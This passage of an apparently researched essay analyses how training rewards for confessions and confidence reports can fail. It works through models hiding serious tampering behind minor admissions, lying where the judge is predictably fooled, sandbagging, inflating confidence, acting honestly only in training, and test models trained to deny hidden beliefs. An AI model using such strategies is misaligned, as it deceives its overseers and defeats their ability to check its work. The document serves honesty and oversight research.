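An average over many kinds of fault can hide this. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of honest admissions and 30% of denials when the fault is hard-coded test outputs, but 40% of honest admissions and 80% of denials when the fault is deliberate underperformance. If four-fifths of the faults are hard-coded outputs, the averages are 84% for admissions and 40% for denials. The developer would think that honesty earns much more reward than lying, but a model that treats the two faults differently gets the most reward by admitting hard-coded outputs and denying deliberate underperformance.

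### Confessing when unsure

Often a model isn't certain whether it has committed a fault. Let s be the probability that it has. We then need two more acceptance rates for the cases where it hasn't: g for a true denial and f for a false admission. Confessing earns sh + (1 − s)f on average, and denying earns sd + (1 − s)g. As long as the judge favours the truth in both cases, confessing pays if s is above

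(g − f) / [(g − f) + (h − d)].

With a perfect judge, the threshold is 50%. If the judge accepts 90% of true reports of either kind, 10% of false admissions and 50% of false denials, the threshold rises to about 67%. A model that is 60% sure it broke an instruction would do best by denying it, even though h exceeds d by a wide margin. If the judge still accepts 90% of true reports but accepts 80% of false admissions and only 10% of false denials, the threshold falls to about 11%, and the model would learn to confess to faults it probably didn't commit.

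This matters for OpenAI's results because nearly all of its model's failures to confess came from real confusion. A judge that overlooks too many faults would make a model less willing to confess when it is unsure whether it did something wrong, and the developer couldn't easily tell whether a missing confession came from the judge's errors or the model's confusion.

### OpenAI's weak-judge experiment

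OpenAI tested whether a weak judge can still reward honest confessions. The tasks set the number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. Barak and colleagues report that the same weaker OpenAI model judged both the answers and the confessions, and that it wasn't very good at counting.

The model learned to exploit this, for instance by labeling answers with false word counts. During training, the judge detected fewer and fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. But when the model had broken the limits, it admitted this more and more often in its confessions to the same judge, reaching nearly 100% of the time by the end. When the model had kept to the limits, the judge's verdicts on its answers were mostly correct, and its confessions were correct even more often.

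The judge missed bad counts more often as training went on, which suggests that false denials became more likely to succeed, at least for the answers that had fooled it. Confessions became more honest anyway, so h presumably stayed above d. This supports Barak and colleagues' explanation that admitting a wrong count is easy, and that the judge can easily verify the error once the confession points it out. It also shows that a judge can be useful for judging a model's confessions even when the model can fool it about its answers.

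However, word counts are an unusually favourable case. All the evidence is in the answer, and a judge that can't reliably count 18 words while reading a long letter may be able to when it checks a single sentence. The model also often had reason to know about the fault, because it had decided in its reasoning to approximate the counts. Hidden motives, invented sources and subtle security flaws lack at least one of these advantages. The experiment shows that h can exceed d with a weak judge, but it covers only one task, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

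A useful extension would measure h and d directly. A developer could take answers with known faults, write an honest admission and a persuasive denial for each, and count how many of each the judge accepts. She could do this for each kind of fault before any training, and exclude the kinds for which the judge accepts more denials than admissions. The denials would have to be as persuasive as those a trained model could write, or the test would underestimate d.

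### Random and systematic errors

The effect of an error on honesty depends on whether it favours some reports over others. Suppose a judge of confessions fails half the time, and when it fails, it decides by tossing a coin. If h was 0.9 and d was 0.5, they become 0.7 and 0.5, which halves the advantage of honesty. The advantage would shrink further if the judge failed more often and disappear if it failed every time, but random errors of this kind can't reverse it. More training can make up for the weaker incentive.

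Adding a random amount to the final score doesn't change the best probability to report, which is still p. But if the judge sometimes tosses a coin to decide whether the answer is right, the best report shifts systematically towards 50%, because a proper rule rewards the model for predicting the verdict, including verdicts decided by coin toss. If a fifth of the verdicts are coin tosses, a model whose true probability of being right is 90% does best to report 82%.

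More training can't correct a systematic error in the judge and usually makes the model fit that error more closely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a finding that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are right, which trains models to be overconfident. Suppose such a judge adds a bonus of 0.2 × q to the usual Brier reward for a report of q. If the model believes the probability is p, its expected reward is then highest when it reports p + 0.1, so its reports are 10 percentage points too high, up to the limit of 100%.

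Averaging over the responses in a GRPO group also cancels less of the verifier's error than it would if the errors were independent. In 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers, Xin found that the verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that some of this correlation may reflect how hard each question was. But if a verifier can't parse the way the right answer is usually written, it will reject that answer in all eight responses, and the group will contain no sign of the mistake.

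Xin also cites two results on how random and systematic errors affect accuracy. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors in up to 15% of verdicts lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse, and that the outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than their number. Similarly, when Cai and colleagues used a small language-model judge to reward a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 12.6% to 8.7%, while an imperfect rule-based verifier raised it to 15.9%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the errors of language-model judges are neither uniform nor independent, and depend, for example, on an answer's position and the prompt's phrasing.

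One possible remedy is a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding answers with a calibrated judge, meaning that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are right. A designer could also use such a judge for confidence reports by replacing the right-or-wrong verdict in the Brier score with the judge's probability. The best report would then be the average probability the judge gives to answers of that kind.

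Calibration alone doesn't make this average correct. A judge that gives every answer the overall success rate is calibrated too, but it would train the model to report that rate every time. To reward honest reports, the judge has to be calibrated separately for every kind of answer the model can tell apart, including kinds the designer hasn't thought of.

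## How a model could exploit a reward for honesty

A judge's mistakes do more damage if the model learns to predict them, because it can then tell the truth where the judge would notice a lie and lie elsewhere. A model could also collude with other models, deliberately give wrong answers with 0% confidence, confess small faults to hide a serious one, say what the judge is likely to believe, influence the outcome it has predicted, or be honest only in training.

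### Admitting small faults to hide a large one

A critic of OpenAI's confession method pointed out that a confession could get full marks for completeness and accuracy without mentioning the worst thing the model did. In the critic's example, the model has tampered with a measurement to make its result look better than it is. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering if the confession omits it, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an admission and marking it inaccurate.

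Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 and a misunderstood admission earns nothing. If the judge understands 19 out of 20 admissions, a model that admits the tampering earns 0.95 on average. If the model instead lists a few real but minor faults and leaves out the tampering, it earns 0.999 on average, so it earns more by leaving the tampering out. Barak and colleagues argue that admissions are easy to verify, but that isn't enough here, because the judge is even more likely to accept the incomplete confession.

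The critic suggested a bonus that depends on how bad the worst accurately confessed fault is. A reward for completeness can't replace this bonus because it reaches its maximum as soon as the judge can find nothing missing. If the judge understands an admission with probability u and then adds a bonus of B, admitting the tampering has an expected reward of u(1 + B). This equals 0.999 when B = 0.999/u − 1.

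The bonus also tempts a model that has done nothing serious. It would earn 1 for an honest confession, but 1 + B for an invented fault that the judge believes. Inventing a fault therefore pays if the judge believes it with a probability above 1/(1 + B):

| Chance that the judge understands a real admission | Bonus needed | An invented fault pays if the judge believes it more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 95% of the time |
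| 80% | 0.25 | 80% of the time |
| 50% | 1 | 50% of the time |
| 20% | 4 | 20% of the time |

The first and last columns match because 1/(1 + B) equals u/0.999. A bonus can therefore work only if the judge accepts real admissions more often than invented ones.

The critic thought a bonus would probably be fine for faults with more than a 20% chance of being understood, which should cover most blatant cheating but maybe not deliberate underperformance on hard-to-grade tasks. This seems optimistic near 20%, because a judge that understands only a fifth of real admissions might accept invented ones just as often. Using a single bonus for all faults is even worse. If the designer sets it at 4 to cover obscure faults, a model could collect it by inventing a fault that is easier to believe.

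OpenAI's researchers replied that they were adding a heavy penalty to the reward for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. For admitting the tampering to earn more reward on average than omitting it, the penalty must be more than 49 times the normal reward if the judge detects the omission 0.1% of the time, or more than 4 times if it detects the omission 1% of the time.

If the judge wrongly saw an omission in 1% of complete confessions, such a large penalty would cut an honest model's average reward by about half, so the model might confess to things it probably hadn't done to avoid the penalty. The penalty would also be so rare that, with 32 responses to each prompt, about 97% of groups would contain no penalty even if every response omitted the tampering.

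The researchers also argued that a confession only has to raise an issue, not resolve it. In a hard case under a safety policy, it may be unclear whether the model should refuse or comply, but it is clear that the confession should mention the difficulty. Training could make models mention such difficulties routinely. This training should work for difficulties the judge can recognise from the request, but not for tampering that leaves no trace in what the judge reads.

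Another suggestion was to ask for a second confession about anything the first left out, then a third, and so on. This alone doesn't change the incentive. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, it will also accept "nothing further to report" 99.9% of the time.

There is little evidence yet that models learn to hide large faults in this way. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's method, reports that his team checked the model's mistaken confessions from before confession training and found no deliberate omissions. This is reassuring about the model they tested, but it also means the training had none to remove.

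According to Wu, the judge tended to favour longer confessions, so the model learned to be very verbose. He suggests that longer confessions may also be more likely to count as admissions in the tests, since they contain more sentences that a judge could read as an admission. False confessions increased slightly on some tests, as we would expect if he is right. A judge that favours length rewards a model for listing more faults, even if the model omits the most serious one.

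The closest thing to a real case is the test of deliberate underperformance, where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. As Wu explains, in the original paper a confession only had to suggest that the model had answered problems incorrectly to pass this test, so a confession that left out the motive passed.

When a critic raised this case, OpenAI's researchers agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Finding out why usually takes an experiment, such as running the same prompt without the warning about deployment. They added that a model may not know everything that influenced its output. If so, a confession that leaves out the motive can be honest, but the judge would give the same score to a model that knew its motive and hid it.

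A model may also understate its faults without any strategy. Wu concluded from another group's data that models judge their own work more leniently than other models' work when they review it in a confession-like format. However, he noted that almost all the models rated code by GPT-5 lower than code by the much smaller GPT-5-nano, so they may not be good judges of code.

Even a list of minor faults can be useful to a developer. If a confession mentions a contradictory instruction or a mistake in the reference solution, the developer can correct the training task, which may remove the reason to cheat on it.

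### Saying what the judge would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises a more general objection. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photo of it over the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person who sees the footage will say it is safe.

Suppose the developer trains the AI to answer questions about the vault, and people mark its answers. The AI could learn to report what it has worked out itself, which Christiano and colleagues call *direct translation*. Or it could become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answer whenever people judge the footage correctly. If people are fooled on 10 questions out of 1,000, the simulator gets 1,000 points and the translator gets 990.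 If the developer could remove those 10 questions, the two would tie, so the reward still wouldn't favor direct translation.

The objection applies to confessions if a model does something wrong that a person would struggle to notice. A simulator would confess only what a person could see, which might be nothing. Checking that denial is as hard as checking the original answer, so the judge loses the advantage it has with admissions. The model doesn't have to be scheming for this to happen. It learned in pre-training to predict what people write, so writing what a person would say about its work may be easier for it than reporting on its own internal states.

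OpenAI's researchers conceded that a model might well learn to say whatever would get past the judge if it could predict this perfectly. But they argued that a model with imperfect predictions does better to be honest, because the judge is very likely to accept an admission as true.

How imperfect a model's predictions of the judge must be for honesty to be its best strategy depends on the judge. Suppose the judge detects a certain fault 30% of the time and accepts 90% of honest admissions. A model that can't predict when the judge will detect the fault earns an average of 0.7 by denying it and 0.9 by admitting it, so it should always admit it. A model that can predict this perfectly would deny the fault whenever the judge was going to miss it and admit it otherwise, earning an average of 0.97.

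Between these extremes, the model gains by denying a fault only when it is more than 90% sure that the judge will miss it. Suppose the model's predictions are right 75% of the time, both when the judge would notice the fault and when it wouldn't. When the model predicts a miss, it is then right 87.5% of the time, so honesty is still its best strategy. If its predictions are right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 95.5%, and the model does best by lying in about two-thirds of all cases. Lying becomes worthwhile once the accuracy of its predictions exceeds about 79%.

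The argument from uncertainty fails if the judge almost never notices the fault. In the tampering example, a model could leave the tampering out of its report every time without predicting anything about the particular case. A developer could make the judge harder to predict by varying its checks, but this would help only if some of the checks detected the fault.

Others replied that training rarely creates behaviour from nothing. A pre-trained model can already imitate both honest and deceitful people, and fine-tuning strengthens some of these tendencies over others. If the honest tendency is strong enough before fine-tuning, a few mistaken rewards may not matter. Critics answered that these mistakes aren't random. Correct verdicts reward both the translator and the simulator, but mistaken ones reward only the simulator, so honesty would depend entirely on how strong the honest tendency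 was at the start.

It is hard to say how large that head start is. Li, Phuong and Tan taught GPT-4.1 honesty on school questions, and it carried over to hidden objectives. But their examples had reliable labels, so a model learning to simulate the judge would have seen no cases where the judge was fooled.

OpenAI's weak-judge experiment is closer to the problem, because the model learned to fool the judge about its word counts but still confessed to the same judge. Wu expects that confessions would be much less accurate without the confession reward, but his team didn't run that comparison. The judge could also check a wrong count once the confession pointed it out, whereas in the vault example it might have no way to see behind the photo.

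The critic with the tampering example expects confession training to help against blatant cheating by early human-level systems, but not much against superintelligent ones or on tasks that are hard to grade. Defenders of the method say that Christiano and colleagues were looking for a solution that works in the worst case, and that a method can be useful even if it fails there. They could both be right, in which case how long the method stays useful depends on whether judges improve as fast as models get better at predicting them.

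### Influencing the predicted outcome

Confidence reports have a different weakness, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on the assumption that the report doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption fails if someone acts on the report before the outcome is settled. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study such reports in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. A prediction is *performative* if making it can change what happens, as a public forecast about the stock market might.

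The same thing could happen in training if a judge sees the model's stated confidence before it grades the answer. Suppose that, for some kind of answer, the judge accepts 30% of those with a stated confidence of 0% and 80% of those with a stated confidence of 100%. At a confidence of q, the chance of acceptance is

f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.

An honest report has to be accurate after the judge has read it. Here that report is 60%, because f(0.6) = 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a *fixed point*.

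The average Brier penalty is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.3 − 0.1q.

The average penalty keeps falling as the reported probability q rises to 1. It is 0.24 for an honest report of 60% and 0.20 for a report of 100%. The model therefore does best by claiming certainty about an answer that the judge will accept 80% of the time.

To see why proper rules fail here, recall that each one comes from a convex curve G. The expected score is now G(q) + (f(q) − q)G′(q), and as q rises it changes at the rate

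f′(q)G′(q) + (f(q) − q)G″(q).

If the report has no influence, f′ is zero and the expected score is highest at the honest report, as usual. If it does have influence, the second term is zero at a fixed point but the first usually isn't, so the model can do better by moving away from honesty. When the best report is between 0 and 1, its error is

q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q)/G″(q).

For the Brier score, this is f′(q)(q − ½). With a weaker influence of f(q) = 0.48 + 0.2q, the honest report is still 60%, but the best report is about 63%, which makes the true chance about 61%.

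The distortion is much larger if training also rewards correctness, because the model then gains directly from persuading the judge. When the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, the curve is G(q) = q², and the error is f′(q) · q. With the weaker influence, the best report becomes 80% for an answer that the judge accepts 64% of the time. This reward removes the incentive for deliberate errors, but it makes a model exaggerate more when the judge can read its confidence.

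The simplest remedy is to hide the model's confidence from the judge until the judge has graded the answer. Grading by exact match against an answer key has the same effect, since the key doesn't change with the model's confidence.

A designer who can't hide the report may be able to choose a better scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if there are only two outcomes and the report's influence is limited, some rules put the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer wants. The error formula suggests that G′/G″ has to be small everywhere, and for G(q) = e^(kq) this ratio is 1/k. In the example with the stronger influence, k = 10 gives a best report of 70% when the true chance is 65%, and k = 50 gives 62% when the true chance is 61%.

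These rules would be hard to use in training. With k = 10, the penalty for a small misreport is about 22,000 times as large near 100% as near 0%, so the model would learn very little about its low probabilities. For predictions with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee that the highest-scoring reports are arbitrarily close to fixed points.

They also consider other definitions of the best report. A report is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces, treating those outcomes as given. Suppose the model starts by always reporting 100%, and the judge accepts 80% of the answers. Training on those recorded verdicts moves the report to 80%, which lowers the acceptance rate to 70%. The next two rounds move the report to 70% and then 65%, approaching the honest 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't work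 like this, because it credits each report with the verdict it helped to bring about.

Some predictions are useful only if people act on them. A hospital might want a model to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, so that staff can intervene. The designer could withhold a random sample of the estimates until the outcomes are known and score the model only on those. Honesty would again be the best strategy, and the model would learn to report the risk if staff are not warned, which may be what they want to know. But staff would get no warning in the sampled cases.

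There can also be more than one honest report. Suppose that if a widely read forecast gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, customers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If the forecast is 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that each is accurate once published, but the average Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A model trained on this score would do better by predicting the failure and causing it.

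### Being honest only in training

A training reward applies only to the reports a model makes in training. A model that could tell when it was in training could be honest then and dishonest in deployment without losing any reward. This could happen without the model having any aim, if it learned to be honest only on tasks that resemble the training tasks. Or the model might have an aim that a false report would serve.

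For a model with such an aim, let t be its estimate of the chance that it is in training. Let r be the extra reward for honesty in training, and v the value to the model of a successful lie in use, measured on the same scale. Honesty is its best strategy if

t · r > (1 − t) · v.

If the model thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in training (t = 50%), honesty is its best choice unless the lie is worth more than the reward. If it thinks the chance is one in a million, a lie worth slightly more than a millionth of the reward is worth telling.

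The critic with the tampering example argued that models may often be this confident, especially about rare and serious acts. For instance, a model may never try to copy itself out of its developer's computers during training. The developer would have to stage an attempt, or train on a record of something the model didn't do, and the model might recognise the difference.

Another critic argued that a model aware enough to keep incriminating statements out of its chain of thought would be just as careful in its confessions. OpenAI's researchers replied that it isn't clear a model can avoid being honest in either. They accept that models may get better at telling whether they are in training. A model with long-term goals that knew someone was monitoring its confessions might then try to shape them.

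### Planted faults, stronger judges and trained habits

One proposed answer is for the trainers to plant hard-to-notice opportunities to cheat and tell the judge what to look for. The judge can then accept honest admissions and reject denials, even when the fault is subtle.

A few planted cases could change the incentive considerably. The judge in the earlier example detects tampering 0.1% of the time and recognizes 95% of admissions. If it makes no mistakes in planted cases and the model can't tell which cases are planted, admitting the tampering earns a higher expected reward than hiding it once planted cases make up about 5% of the total. If the judge recognizes only 20% of admissions in the other cases, the share has to be about 44%.

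Using planted cases fails if the model can recognise them, which is one reason Barak and colleagues prefer ordinary tasks. Another is that the computing power spent on confessions can then grow with the rest of training. The two approaches could be combined by hiding planted faults among ordinary tasks.

Li, Phuong and Tan tested a mild form of planting. Their planted faults were false answers to school questions, which they used as examples to imitate rather than in a reward. In similar experiments at Anthropic, training on honest admissions raised average honesty from 27% to 52% in five settings unlike the training data, three of which used models that had been taught to lie. These experiments show that honesty can spread from known faults to others, but not what would happen if a model tried to tell the two apart.

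A second answer is to give the judge more computation than the model it grades. OpenAI's researchers said they were exploring this but gave no results. In the tampering example, the judge's chance of noticing would have to rise from 0.1% to over 5% if it still misunderstood 5% of admissions. More computation should reduce the misunderstandings too. But it can't supply evidence the judge never sees, and OpenAI's judge didn't see the chain of thought. The judge also can't reward honesty after training, although it could still detect some lies.

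The third answer is to make honesty in confessions a habit that the model can't suppress. OpenAI's researchers compare this to training a model always to write an exclamation mark after the word "apple". They think even a superintelligent model might be unable to suppress such a habit, and so might still be honest when it knew it wasn't in training. They expect such a model could instead try to mislead itself by adding material to its own context that made its later confession inaccurate. They don't yet know how to prevent this, but would consider it significant progress if models had to resort to this to cheat.

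A small-scale independent reproduction trained Qwen3-8B on the word-count task, using a program that counted the words to score the confessions. Confessions became more honest over 100 training steps. They stayed honest when the prompt said that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against the model. But a direct order could override the effect of this brief training. When the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures.

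The Anthropic researchers also tried to create a separate output section where the model would always be honest. They never rewarded lies in that section, yet models that had learned to lie about a fact in their ordinary answers lied about it there too. None of the variations they tried did better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it for an honest answer. They remain optimistic that a separate honest section could work. OpenAI's researchers are also optimistic, and think their own results give the idea some support.

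## Checking whether a trained model's reports are honest

A proper reward doesn't guarantee an honest model, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a finished model has to test its reports.

Expected calibration error (ECE), a common first check on confidence reports, can be 0 even when the reports don't help a user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.

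*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a low ECE is also easy to get when accuracy is high. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02, though its confidence is the same when it is wrong as when it is right. On a small test, chance alone can produce a high ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins will have a measured ECE of about 0.1.

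### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score covers both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a tester can separate the two. Group the answers by stated confidence. In each group, let q be the stated confidence, r the share of answers that are right, and w the group's share of all answers. If overall accuracy is a, the average Brier penalty is

Σ w(q − r)² − Σ w(r − a)² + a(1 − a).

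The first term is the calibration error. The second, discrimination, measures how far accuracy in each group differs from overall accuracy, and it lowers the penalty. The last term depends only on how often the model is right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) traces this split to Allan Murphy's 1973 work.

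Take three models that are all right 60% of the time, so that the last term is 0.24 for each. The second and third can both tell the half of their answers with a 90% chance of being right from the half with a 30% chance:

| Reports | ECE | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
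| 99% and 50% | 0.145 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.174 | 0.81 |

The third model has the worst ECE, but it is much more useful than the first. A developer could correct its reports without further training by converting every 99% to 90% and every 50% to 30%. No conversion can help the first model, because it gives every answer the same number.

Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in five small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 factual and mathematical questions, they compared the models' stated confidence, rescaled to improve its calibration, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but only half the discrimination (0.032 against 0.064), so its Brier penalty was higher (0.171 against 0.147). A developer who chose by ECE would have picked stated confidence, the less informative signal. The ECE of a third method, a classifier applied to the model's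 internal states, fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used 10 bins instead of 15.

Training with a proper reward can leave the same gap. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. They attribute this to the model's behavior before training, when it stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses and so had few chances to learn when low confidence earns a higher reward. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Comparing accuracy and average confidence across an easy set and a hard one is an inexpensive test that anyone can run on a finished model.

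### Counting missed and false confessions

Confessions need more than one number too. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 tasks, works out independently which answers contain a fault, and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Model confesses | Model doesn't confess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No fault | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The model had a fault in 100 of 1,000 cases and failed to confess in 40 of those 100. It therefore missed 40% of its faults, though these misses were 4% of all cases. It also confessed in 18 of the 900 cases without a fault, a false-confession rate of 2%. The 4% figure, like OpenAI's 4.4%, depends on how common faults are, so a tester could bring it close to zero by adding easy tasks on which the model does nothing wrong.

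The false-confession rate matters most when faults are rare. Suppose the same model, once deployed, commits a fault in 1% of 10,000 answers. It will confess to 60 of the 100 faults, but also to 198 faults that it didn't commit, so only 23% of its confessions will be true. Checking every confession may still be worthwhile if each check takes a minute, but not if it takes a day.

Researchers who want a single figure often use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faults confessed and the share of clean answers reported as clean. Here it is 79%, the average of 60% and 98%. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common faults are, and a model that never confesses gets only 50%. But it gives the two error rates equal weight, even though one kind of error is usually worse than the other.

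Small samples are a further problem, especially for rare kinds of fault. Even if a model confesses to all 30 faults of some kind in a test, its true rate of missed confessions could be nearly 10%.

### Did the model know better?

The 40 missed confessions might be lies or honest mistakes. Training the model to check its work better would help with mistakes, but it might only make a lying model better at hiding things. To tell lies from mistakes, a tester has to establish what the model believed.

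Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sort the possible evidence into three kinds:

- **Behaviour.** The model states the belief somewhere else, such as in its chain of thought or in reply to a neutral question, or it acts on the belief in another task.
- **Origin.** The tester knows how the model acquired the belief, for example because the prompt contained the fact or because the fact is so widely known that the model must have met it in training.
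- **Internal states.** The tester finds a representation of the belief inside the model. In practice it is hard to get enough reliable evidence this way.

They don't think any one of these is enough by itself. Questioning can also change what it is meant to measure. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but opening words that contain part of the answer may create the belief being tested. Even if the model clearly knows something in one conversation, it might not have used that knowledge in the conversation where it said something false.

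Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so the researchers didn't have to create a test case. When asked the same question several times, the models occasionally answer correctly. Some of the correct details would be hard to guess, such as the use of candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man as symbols of the protests, which suggests that the models know the facts they usually deny. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own responses as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model, so the falsehoods were not just due to ignorance.

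If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that suggests a sincere mistake, but it can't rule out a lie, because a model that had learned to deny something very consistently would also repeat its answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same trivia questions and then sampled three more answers to each. One model repeated its error in all three extra answers for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight.

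### Test models with known beliefs

To test whether a method detects lies, researchers need models that are known to lie. They often train models to do this, but Cooney and colleagues argue that many of these models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

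They therefore made 13 test models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, using seven hidden behaviours. They wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it privately but deny it when asked. They collected the model's responses under that prompt, had a stronger model tidy them up, and trained Qwen to produce them without the prompt.

One test model believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing it, and then answers that it has no information.

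The models had been trained to write this reasoning, so the reasoning alone didn't prove much. Cooney and colleagues also gave some of the models tasks unlike those in training, where the belief would be useful but nobody asked about it. The older Qwen models with a belief about gender used it in 60% of these tasks, and the newer ones used it in 78%. A model trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

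Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Three detectors that use a model's internal activations or output probabilities had balanced accuracies of 81% to 85% on prompted lies, but only 50% to 65% on the trained test models. The one that reached 65% uses the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?". A language-model judge that read the chain of thought reached 82%, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the chain of thought revealed the belief, which favours such a judge.

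To prove that a test model is lying, researchers have to detect its real belief somehow, so they can't include models whose lies leave no trace. Lie detectors may therefore do better on these test models than on a model that hides its beliefs well. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can contribute to a broader investigation but can't justify confident claims about what a model believes.

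### Models that confess to things they weren't trained to do

Cooney and colleagues also asked ordinary models about four of the hidden behaviours. There were 40 questions for each behaviour, and none of these models had been through the training that instils it. The number of false confessions was:

| Hidden behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing academic citations | 8 (20%) | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
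| Steering users away from harming animals | 8 (20%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Giving certain users only positive feedback | 8 (20%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Promoting itself over other models | 7 (17.5%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |

An admission from Llama is therefore weak evidence. If a version of Llama trained to invent citations admitted it in reply to 30% of the questions, the ordinary model might have made the same admission in reply to 20%. A tester should ask the ordinary model the same questions and count only the difference between the two rates.

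Some of Llama's admissions may not be entirely false, because ordinary models sometimes invent citations too. But that doesn't explain why, on another list of 22 questions, ordinary Llama said it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose to users. Cooney and colleagues suspect that it is poor at reporting on itself. Many earlier studies of hidden objectives used this model, including the main test of Dietz and colleagues' honest persona. That persona rarely marked clean responses as failures, so training may correct the problem, at least when a model reviews a particular answer instead of describing itself in general.

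### Rewording the question

Llama's answers to that list also varied with the wording. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". A version trained to pursue a hidden objective gave the same two answers, so a tester could not have used either question to tell the two models apart.

Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answer 100 trivia questions, one of which they later dropped because the correct answer was disputed. They kept each answer fixed and asked the model three times how confident it was in that answer. The second request paraphrased the first, and the third asked for the chance that the answer was wrong.

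Confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% mark. If a developer had set the system to show only answers with confidence above 80%, whether those answers appeared would have depended on the wording of a question that users never see.

Meyer and colleagues stress that the sample is small. Between four and nine answers crossed the threshold in each comparison, and each model made only eight or nine errors, so a single error could change the AUROC by more than 0.1. Grading mistakes also matter in a sample this small. Automatic matching had marked several correct answers wrong, and fixing these by hand raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so a tester should read the apparent errors before concluding that the model is overconfident.

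Ghosh and colleagues changed the format of the question more drastically. They asked models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose between answering and passing. The three kinds of report hardly agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. One reason is that the models gave a number of at least 90 in 87% of cases, which leaves little variation to compare. But some of the reports were also inconsistent with each other. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so passing made sense only when confidence was below two-thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had reported at least 90% confidence.

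None of these tests used a model trained with a scoring rule to report its confidence. Such training might make confidence steadier in general, or only for the exact prompt used in training. A tester can check by asking for the same report in several ways and treating the spread in the answers as part of the model's error.

### Faults of the model's own

The easiest way to test confessions is to insert a faulty answer into the conversation as if the model had written it, and then ask the model to account for it. The tester knows exactly what is wrong and can make the fault as serious as she likes. But a model may judge an inserted answer differently from one it wrote itself.

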